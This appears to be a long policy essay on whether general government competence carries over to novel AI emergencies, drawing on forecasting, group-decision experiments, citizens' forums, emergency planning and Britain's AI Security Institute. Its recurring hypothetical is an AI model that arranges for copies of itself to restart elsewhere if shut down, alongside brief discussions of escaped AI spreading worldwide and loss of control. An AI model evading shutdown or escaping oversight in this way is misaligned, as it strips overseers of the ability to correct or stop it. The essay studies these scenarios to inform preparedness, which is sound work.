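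This is partly because a better forecast often leaves the best decision unchanged. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £200 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If a forecast corrects an official's estimate from 20% to 30%, the official should buy the precaution either way. A correction from 3% to 7% would change the decision, but forecasters find it harder to show that they can tell such small probabilities apart.

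### Which skills carry over to a novel risk

Combining forecasts seems to transfer best. An organisation can take the median of several independent estimates without understanding the subject, and this helped across very different fields in the 2022 tournament. The median cannot correct an error that everyone shares, as happened with the forecasts for the mathematical olympiad. Adding weak forecasters can also make the result worse. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points behind the professionals, while the ten best almost matched them.

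The habit of updating also seems to carry over, since superforecasters revised their views of AI when the evidence changed. Updating helps only if a danger gives warning signs early enough to act on. Calibration carries over less reliably. Overall, participants in the 2022 tournament did much better than the public, but superforecasters gave four AI results an average probability of less than 10%, and all four occurred. A government would need to test its forecasters on the technology in question before relying on their probability estimates.

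A forecasting tournament can have skilled forecasters and still not ask the right questions. In 2026 LEAP asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a company planning for government intervention would still have wanted to know about it. In the case of the model on the rented computers, someone would have to think of the possibility before forecasters could estimate its probability, and thinking of it probably requires an engineer.

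Forecasters' answers can also be misreported. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, pointed out that FRI had reported some answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, when the panellists had instead judged which of these scenarios would best match reality. FRI agreed to correct the report.

Scores barely distinguish between different low estimates of a rare event's probability. If the true chance of extinction from AI is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% has an expected Brier score only about 0.0007 worse than one who says 3%. Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. Someone who thinks these two estimates are equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the lower one from 50% to just 50.7% if humanity survives the century. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Some planners respond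 by comparing policies without using probabilities.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023) provide a little evidence about long-range forecasting. They studied forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell more sharply with the length of the forecast on subjects where specialists had no advantage. Technical knowledge limits who can build AI, as it does with nuclear weapons, so specialists may have an advantage in forecasting AI too. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and AI has changed faster than either specialists or generalists expected.

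## Experiments on group deliberation

Forecasters can work alone and let an organiser combine their estimates, but officials who must act on a danger usually have to meet and talk. If some committees are good at almost any task, a government could set up such committees now and expect them to cope with dangers nobody has described yet. Psychologists have looked for this general ability by giving small groups several tasks and checking whether the groups that did well on one also did well on the others.

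### A common factor in group performance

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, applied a method from intelligence testing to groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise as general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar tendency in groups of two to five, with 699 people in total. In their first experiment, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing.

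To extract a common factor, researchers put all the task scores on the same scale and calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks. A computer then finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between groups. In the simplest case, where all k tasks have the same correlation r with one another, this combination accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

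If the five tasks were unrelated (r = 0), the first factor would explain 20% of the variance, which is the baseline. The average correlation between tasks in the first experiment was 0.28, for which the formula gives 42%. Woolley and colleagues found that the first factor explained 43% and the next factor 18%. In their second experiment, with 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%.

More than half of the variation was therefore specific to particular tasks. The common score correlated strongly with performance on the visual puzzles (0.86) and typing (0.80), but more weakly with moral judgement (0.42) and brainstorming (0.38). Deciding how to handle an unfamiliar danger probably has more in common with the last two.

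At the end of the first experiment, Woolley and colleagues had each group play draughts against a computer, to check whether the common score predicted performance on a new task. The score correlated with the result at 0.52, while the members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which could easily have been chance. Groups scored higher when members shared the talking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. If these results are right, a ministry might improve its committees by changing how they hold meetings, without recruiting cleverer people.

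### Disagreement about the source

Bates and Gupta (2016) reached a different conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people*, which reports three studies with 312 people. They found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups' scores. The studies did not support the idea that groups do better if they contain more women or take turns more equally.

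The replication failed only in part. Bates and Gupta found that groups good at one task tended to be good at the others, but they attributed this to the members' own intelligence. Their three studies were also small, with 26, 40 and 40 groups. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) calculate in *g versus c* that a study needs about 84 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim, Woolley and colleagues combined a much larger set of data, from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found strong support for a common factor. It accounted for an average of 44% of the variation, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.27. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how members worked together was about twice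 as important as their individual skill in predicting a group's score.

However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that Riedl and colleagues included only their own team's studies, about half of them unpublished. In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. The independent researchers often used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Barlow and Dennis, for example, gave 86 online groups three tasks and found a first factor that explained 42% of the variance. This is similar to Woolley's result but only nine percentage points above the 33% that three unrelated tasks would give.

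The most useful figure for a government is the correlation between a group's general score and its performance on a later task. Rowe and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 across 857 groups (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a group in the top half on the general score has about a 58% chance of being in the top half on the later task, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. This correlation directly measures transfer between tasks, and it is small. Most of the later tasks were laboratory exercises or student projects, where general skill ought to help more than it would in an AI emergency.

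Other analyses suggest that groups have several abilities instead of one. *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence*, by Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, pooled data from 745 teams and proposed a more complex structure. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro, a later review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, while performance on tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity had several dimensions. Members of the original team have also refined their model. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, by Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), divides collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning. A novel risk is a badly structured problem, which is the kind of task for which the evidence of a general group ability is weakest.

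### When one person holds the decisive fact

Groups can do well without discussion if their members know enough. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kosinski and colleagues combined people's separate answers to an intelligence test by taking the most common answer to each question. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while simulated groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. Wrong answers tend to be scattered, so the right one can be the most common even if many people miss it. But this method discards a correct answer that only one person knows.

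Even after discussion, a group can miss the best option when each member knows only part of the relevant information. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the best candidate's good qualities among the members, so that each person saw only some of them. These groups had the same information between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining what they know.

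Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). In a hidden profile, members must pool facts they hold separately to find the best answer. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members all had full information. The hidden-profile groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of those that only one member knew.

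Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose five people meet to decide what to do about the model on the rented computers. They can switch the machines off immediately or disconnect them from the network first. Everyone knows that switching them off is quick and legal, and that the cloud company has agreed to it. Only the engineer knows that the model has arranged for copies to start elsewhere if it goes silent, which reverses the decision.

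If p is 30%, each of the shared facts has an 83% chance of coming up, and the engineer's fact has a 30% chance. If the others take it seriously half the time, the group has a 15% chance of making the right decision. A better chair might ask all five what they know that the others may not. If this raises the engineer's chance of mentioning the fact to 90%, the group's chance of making the right decision triples to 45%. But if the ministry has no such engineer, it will miss the fact under either chair.

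Novel risks make this problem worse because few people understand them. In a meeting about a flood, three of the five members might know how fast the river rises, so that fact would have a 66% chance of coming up even with a poor chair. Even a specialist who speaks up may be overruled, like the FDA pharmacologist who objected to the cholesterol drug MER/29.

Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that when groups knew which member was the expert on which subject, they discussed more of the information that only some members had. In a study of 135 groups, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members disagreed at the start were more likely to reach the right answer, even when nobody initially favoured it. Any organisation can adopt these practices without understanding AI, so they are good examples of general competence that would transfer to AI risks.

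Hidden-profile experiments may exaggerate the problem. Researchers design the task so that shared information points to the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often this happens in government. Most participants are students who have just met, while officials who have worked together for years may know whom to ask. However, professional experience does not remove the tendency to favor shared information. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) showed members of 24 medical teams different versions of an interview with a patient. The teams were more likely to discuss details that everyone had seen, and raised them earlier.

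### Citizens' deliberation about AI

Governments and companies have also asked members of the public to deliberate about AI. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss an issue for several days and write recommendations. A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures participants' opinions before and after they read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts.

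Deliberation can greatly change opinions on questions of value. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss national policy. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to leave the country fell from 79% to 40%. By contrast, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk barely changed one another's minds, although they were debating probabilities rather than government policy.

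In most of the forums on AI, participants have been willing to accept a technology under certain conditions. In 2025 Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford ran an online forum with about 500 people from the United States and India on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more willing to let agents do these higher-risk tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. Meta, Microsoft and other companies took part in the project, but the results do not bind them.

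An earlier forum that Meta organised with Stanford in 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most thought it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans or use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. Such results help a company decide how to design its product. But when a company chooses the subject, participants may never get to discuss whether it should build the product at all.

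A smaller British exercise shows most clearly how people handle a trade-off. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days and heard from expert witnesses. The jurors chose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. Britain's data protection regulator drew on their conclusions in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

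The best case that a deliberative forum influenced legislation comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers from those who replied. They spent a day online discussing what to do about misleading material, including fake advertisements made with AI. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, said more than 85% supported the resulting measures. In July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who their advertisers are. Politicians already had good reasons to act against online fraud, so it is hard to tell how much the forum contributed.

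A forum can also have little influence because it meets too late. In Belgium, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and wrote recommendations on AI for Belgian and European leaders. Negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the European Union's AI Act in December 2023.

People invited at random can still decline, so those who take part are not a random sample. In Taiwan, only about one in 440 of the phone numbers contacted led to a participant. Organisers can balance a group by age, sex and region, but people who spend a day discussing AI probably differ from others in their interest in technology and their trust in government.

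### Deciding the rules before an emergency

These forums are good evidence that ordinary people can weigh competing values and accept a compromise, and decisions reached this way may have more public support. They provide no evidence that deliberation can diagnose a technical fault, because the participants learned the technical facts from experts the organisers had picked, and nobody asked them to work out what a misbehaving system was doing. None of the forums had to produce a decision within hours. Even in Taiwan, which moved quickly, almost four months passed between the forum and the law.

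AI may make deliberation faster. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, that reads the opinions of people in a small group and drafts a statement they might all accept. In experiments in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. A government could use such a tool to consult hundreds of people in an afternoon, but collecting their opinions would not show whether an AI model had escaped.

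Supporters of deliberation could reply that a society can deliberate before an emergency, deciding who may order a shutdown, how long the order lasts and how much risk of a mistake is acceptable. Britain already does something similar under the Civil Contingencies Act. Ministers can make emergency regulations quickly, but the regulations lapse within seven days of being laid before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and even with approval they last no more than 30 days.

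A citizens' assembly might decide that letting a dangerous AI model escape is as bad as ten mistaken shutdowns. If p is the probability that the model is escaping, the expected harm, measured in mistaken shutdowns, is 10p from waiting and 1 − p from shutting it down. Officials should therefore shut the model down when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the assembly thinks an escape is as bad as 100 mistaken shutdowns, the threshold falls to about 1%.

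This division of labour is good because the ratio is a question of values, on which the public has as much right to an opinion as any engineer. It also lets officials act in minutes on a choice that citizens took weeks to make. But someone must still estimate p at the time, and the rule must cover what is happening. For example, an assembly that had imagined only a model running in a data centre might have given officials no power over copies on home computers.

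## Planning studies of what an AI emergency would require

A rule agreed in advance covers only events that someone has imagined. Emergency planners have faced this problem for decades, because the next disaster rarely matches the last one. They rely partly on some of the work being the same whatever has gone wrong.

### Demands from the hazard and from the response

Much of the evidence for this comes from the Disaster Research Center, which the sociologists E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes helped set up at Ohio State University in 1963. Over the next three decades, its researchers did more than 500 field studies of natural and technological disasters. They distinguished between the demands that come from the hazard and those that come from the response.

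Hazard-generated demands differ from one disaster to the next. An earthquake requires people to search collapsed buildings, and a chemical leak requires them to track drifting gas. Response-generated demands recur across disasters and arise because many organisations are trying to help at once. Somebody has to pass information between them, keep assessing the situation, send staff and equipment where they are most useful, and settle who has authority over what. The response often causes as much trouble as the disaster itself.

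This research is some of the best evidence that competence transfers, because it comes from real emergencies. A city that has learned to coordinate its police and hospitals during floods should also coordinate them better after an explosion. But most of it concerns local disasters in richer countries. Quarantelli himself thought that catastrophes, which overwhelm most of a region's own services, differ in kind from ordinary disasters and need somewhat different planning.

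In an emergency involving rented computers, the ministry, the AI developer and the cloud company would have to share information and agree on who decides. Unlike a flood, an AI model might be able to read officials' email. If it could, the three organizations would need technical advice to communicate safely, so even coordination, the most general part of the response, would depend on knowledge of the hazard.

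### All-hazards planning and its critics

All-hazards planning applies this research by preparing first for the tasks that most disasters share. A hospital, for example, needs a generator whether a storm or an AI-assisted cyberattack has cut off its power. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises local governments to write one basic plan and add annexes for particular hazards. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that Britain also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert teams that could help in any emergency.

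In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke criticized plans that stretch this reasoning too far. He called them "fantasy documents", plans for events nobody had managed before, which reassured the public by treating a new danger as a version of an old one. American officials, for example, based their plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war partly on experience with floods and hurricanes. The comparison made the evacuation plans look credible, but nobody had good reason to think they would work.

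Planning for common consequences is also less useful before any harm has occurred. A basic plan can help a government look after people once the power has failed, but it won't help officials stop an AI model that is about to cut the power off. Supporters can reply that annexes to the plan would cover this. The annex for AI would then have to contain most of what a government needs to prevent the disaster.

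General preparation looks more useful if AI accidents become common and varied, because no government could write a separate annex for every kind. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, argues that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of economies that rely on AI, and that resilience should therefore be a core part of national AI strategy. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise concludes that uncertainty about AI scenarios calls for better-informed policymakers and a fast response. Most general plans, however, could not handle even a single irreversible accident.

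### Planning without a forecast

Capability-based planning is a way to decide which abilities a plan should include. It came from defence, where American planners after the Cold War no longer had one main enemy to prepare for. In a method that Paul Davis of RAND set out in 2002, planners write a varied set of scenarios and list the tasks each would require, before deciding which agency would do them. They then compare the list with what the country can already do, and spend a limited budget on the gaps that matter most across the scenarios.

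A related method, robust decision making, is designed for deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer model to test each of several plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, revise the plan to handle them, and test it again. Finally, they show decision-makers the tradeoffs in choosing each plan, which may do better in some futures but worse in others.

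One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan would have achieved there. The invented scores below show the percentage of harm each plan would prevent.

| Plan | Model in one data centre | Copies on home computers | AI-assisted attack on hospitals | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed shutdown plan | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
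| General crisis centre | 40 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Smaller version of both | 70 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Suppose officials disagree about the probability of the first scenario but think the other two are equally likely. The mixed plan prevents the most harm on average if the first scenario's probability is between about 15% and 60%. An official who estimates 20% and one who estimates 50% can therefore choose the same plan without agreeing on the probability.

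Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this approach for AI. He warns that plans built on a single forecast lead either to gridlock, when people dispute the forecast, or to overconfidence, when they accept it and it turns out to be wrong. The method still depends on which futures analysts include. If nobody had thought of copies on home computers, the table would omit the detailed plan's worst weakness after the hospital attack.

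### Fifteen scenarios, twelve about terrorism

The best-known distorted set of scenarios comes from the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to produce the Target Capabilities List (2007), which set out what the country should be able to do in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards counterterrorism.

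For example, an ability that helps in all 12 terrorism scenarios and none of the other three is useful in 80% of the set, while one that helps in half of the terrorism scenarios and all three of the others is useful in only 60%. If planners had given terrorism and other disasters equal weight, the figures would have been 50% and 75%.

Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, while the department was building this system, and killed more than a thousand people. Mengesha and colleagues note that a set of scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. Capability-based planning avoids having to predict the next disaster, but counting scenarios without weighting them still involves a judgement about what matters.

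### Britain's risk and capability assessments

Britain ranks its emergencies by likelihood and impact in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that, under an older rule, a risk was included only if there was a credible possibility that it would occur within two years. A technology that may become dangerous in four years would probably be left out under that rule.

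The UK government has since extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards, a change the trade publication Professional Security welcomed in its *UK risk register digest*. The horizon remains two years for malicious risks, because the government thinks these change faster. An escaped AI model could fall under either rule, depending on whether officials treated it as an accident or an attack.

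According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment also excludes risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.026% a year, or 26 times the minimum, so even a fairly sceptical forecast would exceed the minimum.

The way the government classifies AI is a larger obstacle. It distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. It classifies AI as chronic, although officials must consider how AI could worsen acute risks such as cyberattacks. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a minister, replied that the science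 department's separate AI risk register already covered such scenarios, but he did not promise to include loss of control in the next register.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing a risk is weak evidence of readiness, as Britain's plan for pandemic influenza shows, but it makes it harder for each department to assume that another is responsible for AI.

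Besides ranking risks, the British government runs a National Capabilities Assessment to examine whether it could cope with the worst cases it considers plausible. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the latest assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how well the government did or how rigorously the team challenged the results.

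The assessment starts from official worst-case scenarios, so it may not test for problems those scenarios omit. Departments could do well on all 23 capabilities without being asked how they would trace an escaped AI model. Mengesha and colleagues still regard the assessment as the only current way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the process exists and lacks only suitable scenarios. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to make changes from 2027.

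### A pilot study for AI

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply the missing scenarios. They worked with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks or accidents, and AI-assisted cyber incidents. For each class they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. A complete set would have 32 scenarios, but the team mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another.

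| Threat class | Questions used to vary the scenarios | Preparation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? | 62% |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? | 57% |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority? Do only a few actors have the capability? | 38% |
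| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? | 36% |

The last column gives the gap between the abilities the scenarios called for and those a competent government could improvise in time. The questions make planners consider scenarios other than the one they favour, and they let critics see what the planners left out. The set still isn't neutral, because where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose a more severe one.

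The researchers then listed 65 abilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For a given ability and scenario, a rater first answers three questions, which the team calls gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the ability, whether a generally competent government could use it in time without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores, from 1 to 3, how much the ability would help and how much it would harm others.

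Timing affects these answers because officials can improvise more if they wait, but may do less good. Raters therefore look for the earliest moment when the need exists, the action could reach its target, and a well-meaning government would know it should act and agree to do so. To decide whether the government could improvise, they consider how long it could wait before the ability became less effective or more harmful. The procedure leaves out the reluctance to act that Krakovna saw during the pandemic, so the ratings may overstate how well a real government would do.

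Only one of the abilities the team rated looked like something a government could usually improvise. Existing institutions partly covered the biological and cyber scenarios, for which states already have health agencies and cyber specialists, but they covered much less of the scenarios involving loss of control and concentration of power. General competence therefore seems to help most where a new danger resembles one the state already handles.

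### How the priorities change with the rule

Mengesha and colleagues asked which abilities a government should want under different decision rules, rather than adding the ratings into a single score. Under a "no-regret" rule, they counted the scenarios in which an ability would help at least partly without doing severe harm. Under stricter rules, they counted only abilities that have no substitute, or only those that would change the course of the crisis.

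Institutional mobilisation (roughly, the ability to get the state's own organisations working on the problem) and joint action with other countries both ranked high under most rules. Under the strictest test of effectiveness, however, mobilisation would change the course of the crisis in only one of 28 scenarios (0.04). Containing deployed systems would do so in nine (0.32), the highest share.

This account of how general and specific abilities differ is plausible. Getting ministries to cooperate helps in almost any crisis and seldom ends one, while cutting off a deployed system helps in fewer cases but can be decisive. A government that chose abilities only by how often they are useful would spend its money on coordination. If it considered only decisive measures, it might acquire the power to shut systems down without an agreed way of deciding when to use it.

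Loss-of-control scenarios also needed many abilities at once, up to 12 of the 13 the team rated. If a response needs 12 things to work and each has an independent 90% chance, it succeeds 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Making one of them certain raises this to 31%. These figures depend heavily on what raters consider necessary, though, and the team's definition includes abilities that matter only because other necessary measures rely on them.

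All these results are preliminary, since the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice. A second decisive case for mobilisation would raise its share from 0.04 to 0.07. The researchers say they consider the ranking tentative and would want a large panel of experts to repeat the work. They also tried using AI models as raters, but nobody has yet properly checked those ratings against human judgement.

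The pilot also can't show how much better a capable state would do than a weak one, because it assumes the same capable government throughout. Mengesha and colleagues suggest auditing real governments separately. In the meantime, they recommend two small steps: naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and checking that officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. Any competent state could do both, but it has to do them before the crisis.

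### Plans for loss of control

Other researchers have studied one danger in more depth. RAND's main plan for loss-of-control incidents, by Somani and colleagues, covers detecting an incident, escalating it to people with the power to act, and containing the damage. It also recommends that governments help protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy of the model, and that developers and governments promote good safety cultures and build security into systems from the start. A good safety culture is fairly general, but protecting weights requires knowledge of how AI companies store and use them.

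Another RAND team, led by Benjamin Boudreaux, published an outline in October 2025 to help governments begin planning. The year before, Wasil and colleagues looked somewhat more broadly at American preparedness, using three scenarios, including loss of control, and borrowing ideas from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. None of these studies covers as many kinds of AI emergency as the pilot, but they give more detail on what officials would have to do.

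Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which it would be extremely costly for people to regain control from those in which it would be impossible. In the first case, an emergency response can still make a difference. In the second, governments have to act beforehand by reducing the ways an AI system could attack society, for example by securing the computers that run power stations. Good crisis management therefore helps much more in the first case, but officials may not know at first which one they are in.

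Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, considered in 2025 what governments could do if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world. His options included shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, and releasing other software to hunt the system. All of them could fail or do enormous harm. More skilful officials would carry out these measures better, but they would still be poor options.

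### Measuring a whole society

Emergency measures may fail, so it matters how well a society could absorb the harm. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. It groups indicators into vulnerability (conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover soon after a shock), and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the danger over a longer period). The framework puts measures of general competence, such as tax revenue and the impartiality of officials, under vulnerability. It puts stockpiles of medicines and the number of cybersecurity staff under coping capacity.

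Their trial on Australia shows why broad scores can mislead. An international index put the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health system capacity in the Global Health Security Index but had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. It also had no rule requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a dangerous virus.

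Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was well prepared overall, because they had no baseline for judging its results. Many of their figures were rankings from other indices, including the health index, and researchers still dispute that index's value in the pandemic. For one entry, Claude, an AI model, graded Australia's arrangements B minus against a NATO standard. They did identify particular weaknesses a government could fix, such as small stockpiles and missing training.

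The framework covers cyber, chemical and biological risks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but decided that researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. The framework also leaves out concentration of power. The pilot found existing institutions least prepared for these two classes of threat.

### Why so few organisations prepare together

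Mengesha argues that better measurement would not be enough, because companies and governments have weak reasons to pay for a joint response. A developer that slows a release or keeps spare staff for emergencies bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. It may also prefer to keep its intentions vague when negotiating with regulators and competitors. If every company reasons this way, each could have a sensible internal policy and still not know what the others would do in a crisis.

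Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites laboratory experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players could avoid a shared disaster if together they contributed enough money. When players did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed. AI companies and governments likewise disagree about which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release.

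His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and when. Officials could discover before an emergency, for instance, that a developer expected the cloud company to cut off a model while the cloud company was waiting for a court order. Participants might put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

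Other dangerous industries have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and an international scale for nuclear accidents gives officials a common vocabulary. But those arrangements developed over decades of experience. Mengesha also admits that companies might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out. The registry is still a proposal. Its author also led the pilot, so the two papers do not support the idea independently.

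### Crisis exercises

All these studies are structured judgements about imagined events. Nobody has observed whether a country that follows their advice copes better with an AI emergency. Exercises add real people making decisions under pressure, but the organisers still invent the crisis and determine how the players' choices affect it.

In RAND's exercise with a simulated National Security Council committee, players struggled to determine who was behind a series of cyberattacks. A foreign state, a terrorist group and an out-of-control AI system would each require a different response, so someone has to supply the technical evidence to tell them apart.

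*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies over several imagined years. Facilitators found that races between players became destabilising and that agreements were difficult to keep. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. Since the designers wrote rules for competition and theft, some of these patterns may reflect their beliefs about AI.

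The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran more practical exercises with AI companies in June and September 2024. They covered security incidents involving AI systems, and the agency used the lessons in an information-sharing guide it published in January 2025. This is a better result than Britain's Exercise Alice, which produced 12 actions that nobody took on, but a guide does not show that a response would succeed.

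Exercises could test general competence more directly. Organisers could randomly assign teams of officials to receive ordinary crisis training, a written AI plan, both or neither. Independent engineers could then judge whether each team noticed the copies before restoring service. Organisers would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70% in the share of teams that did so between any two groups.

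## Governments' record with advanced AI since 2023

Officials have dealt with real AI systems since 2023, and their conduct is the only direct evidence of how governments handle this danger. The evidence covers about three years, a few mostly rich countries, and incidents that did little harm. But unlike players in an exercise, these officials had to respond to companies and AI systems whose behavior was unscripted.

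### Building a testing institute in Britain

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. It modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought COVID-19 vaccines, and in June it appointed a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth (2023) wrote in his first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that the department employed only one full-time researcher with experience of such models when he arrived. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, one of the first AI security institutes, which are government bodies that employ technical staff to test advanced AI systems. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025.

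The institute had to compete with AI companies for staff. It has advertised research jobs paying up to about £145,000, combining a civil service salary with a technical allowance. This is much more than most officials of similar rank earn, though still much less than a leading AI company pays. The institute still attracted senior people from the industry, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

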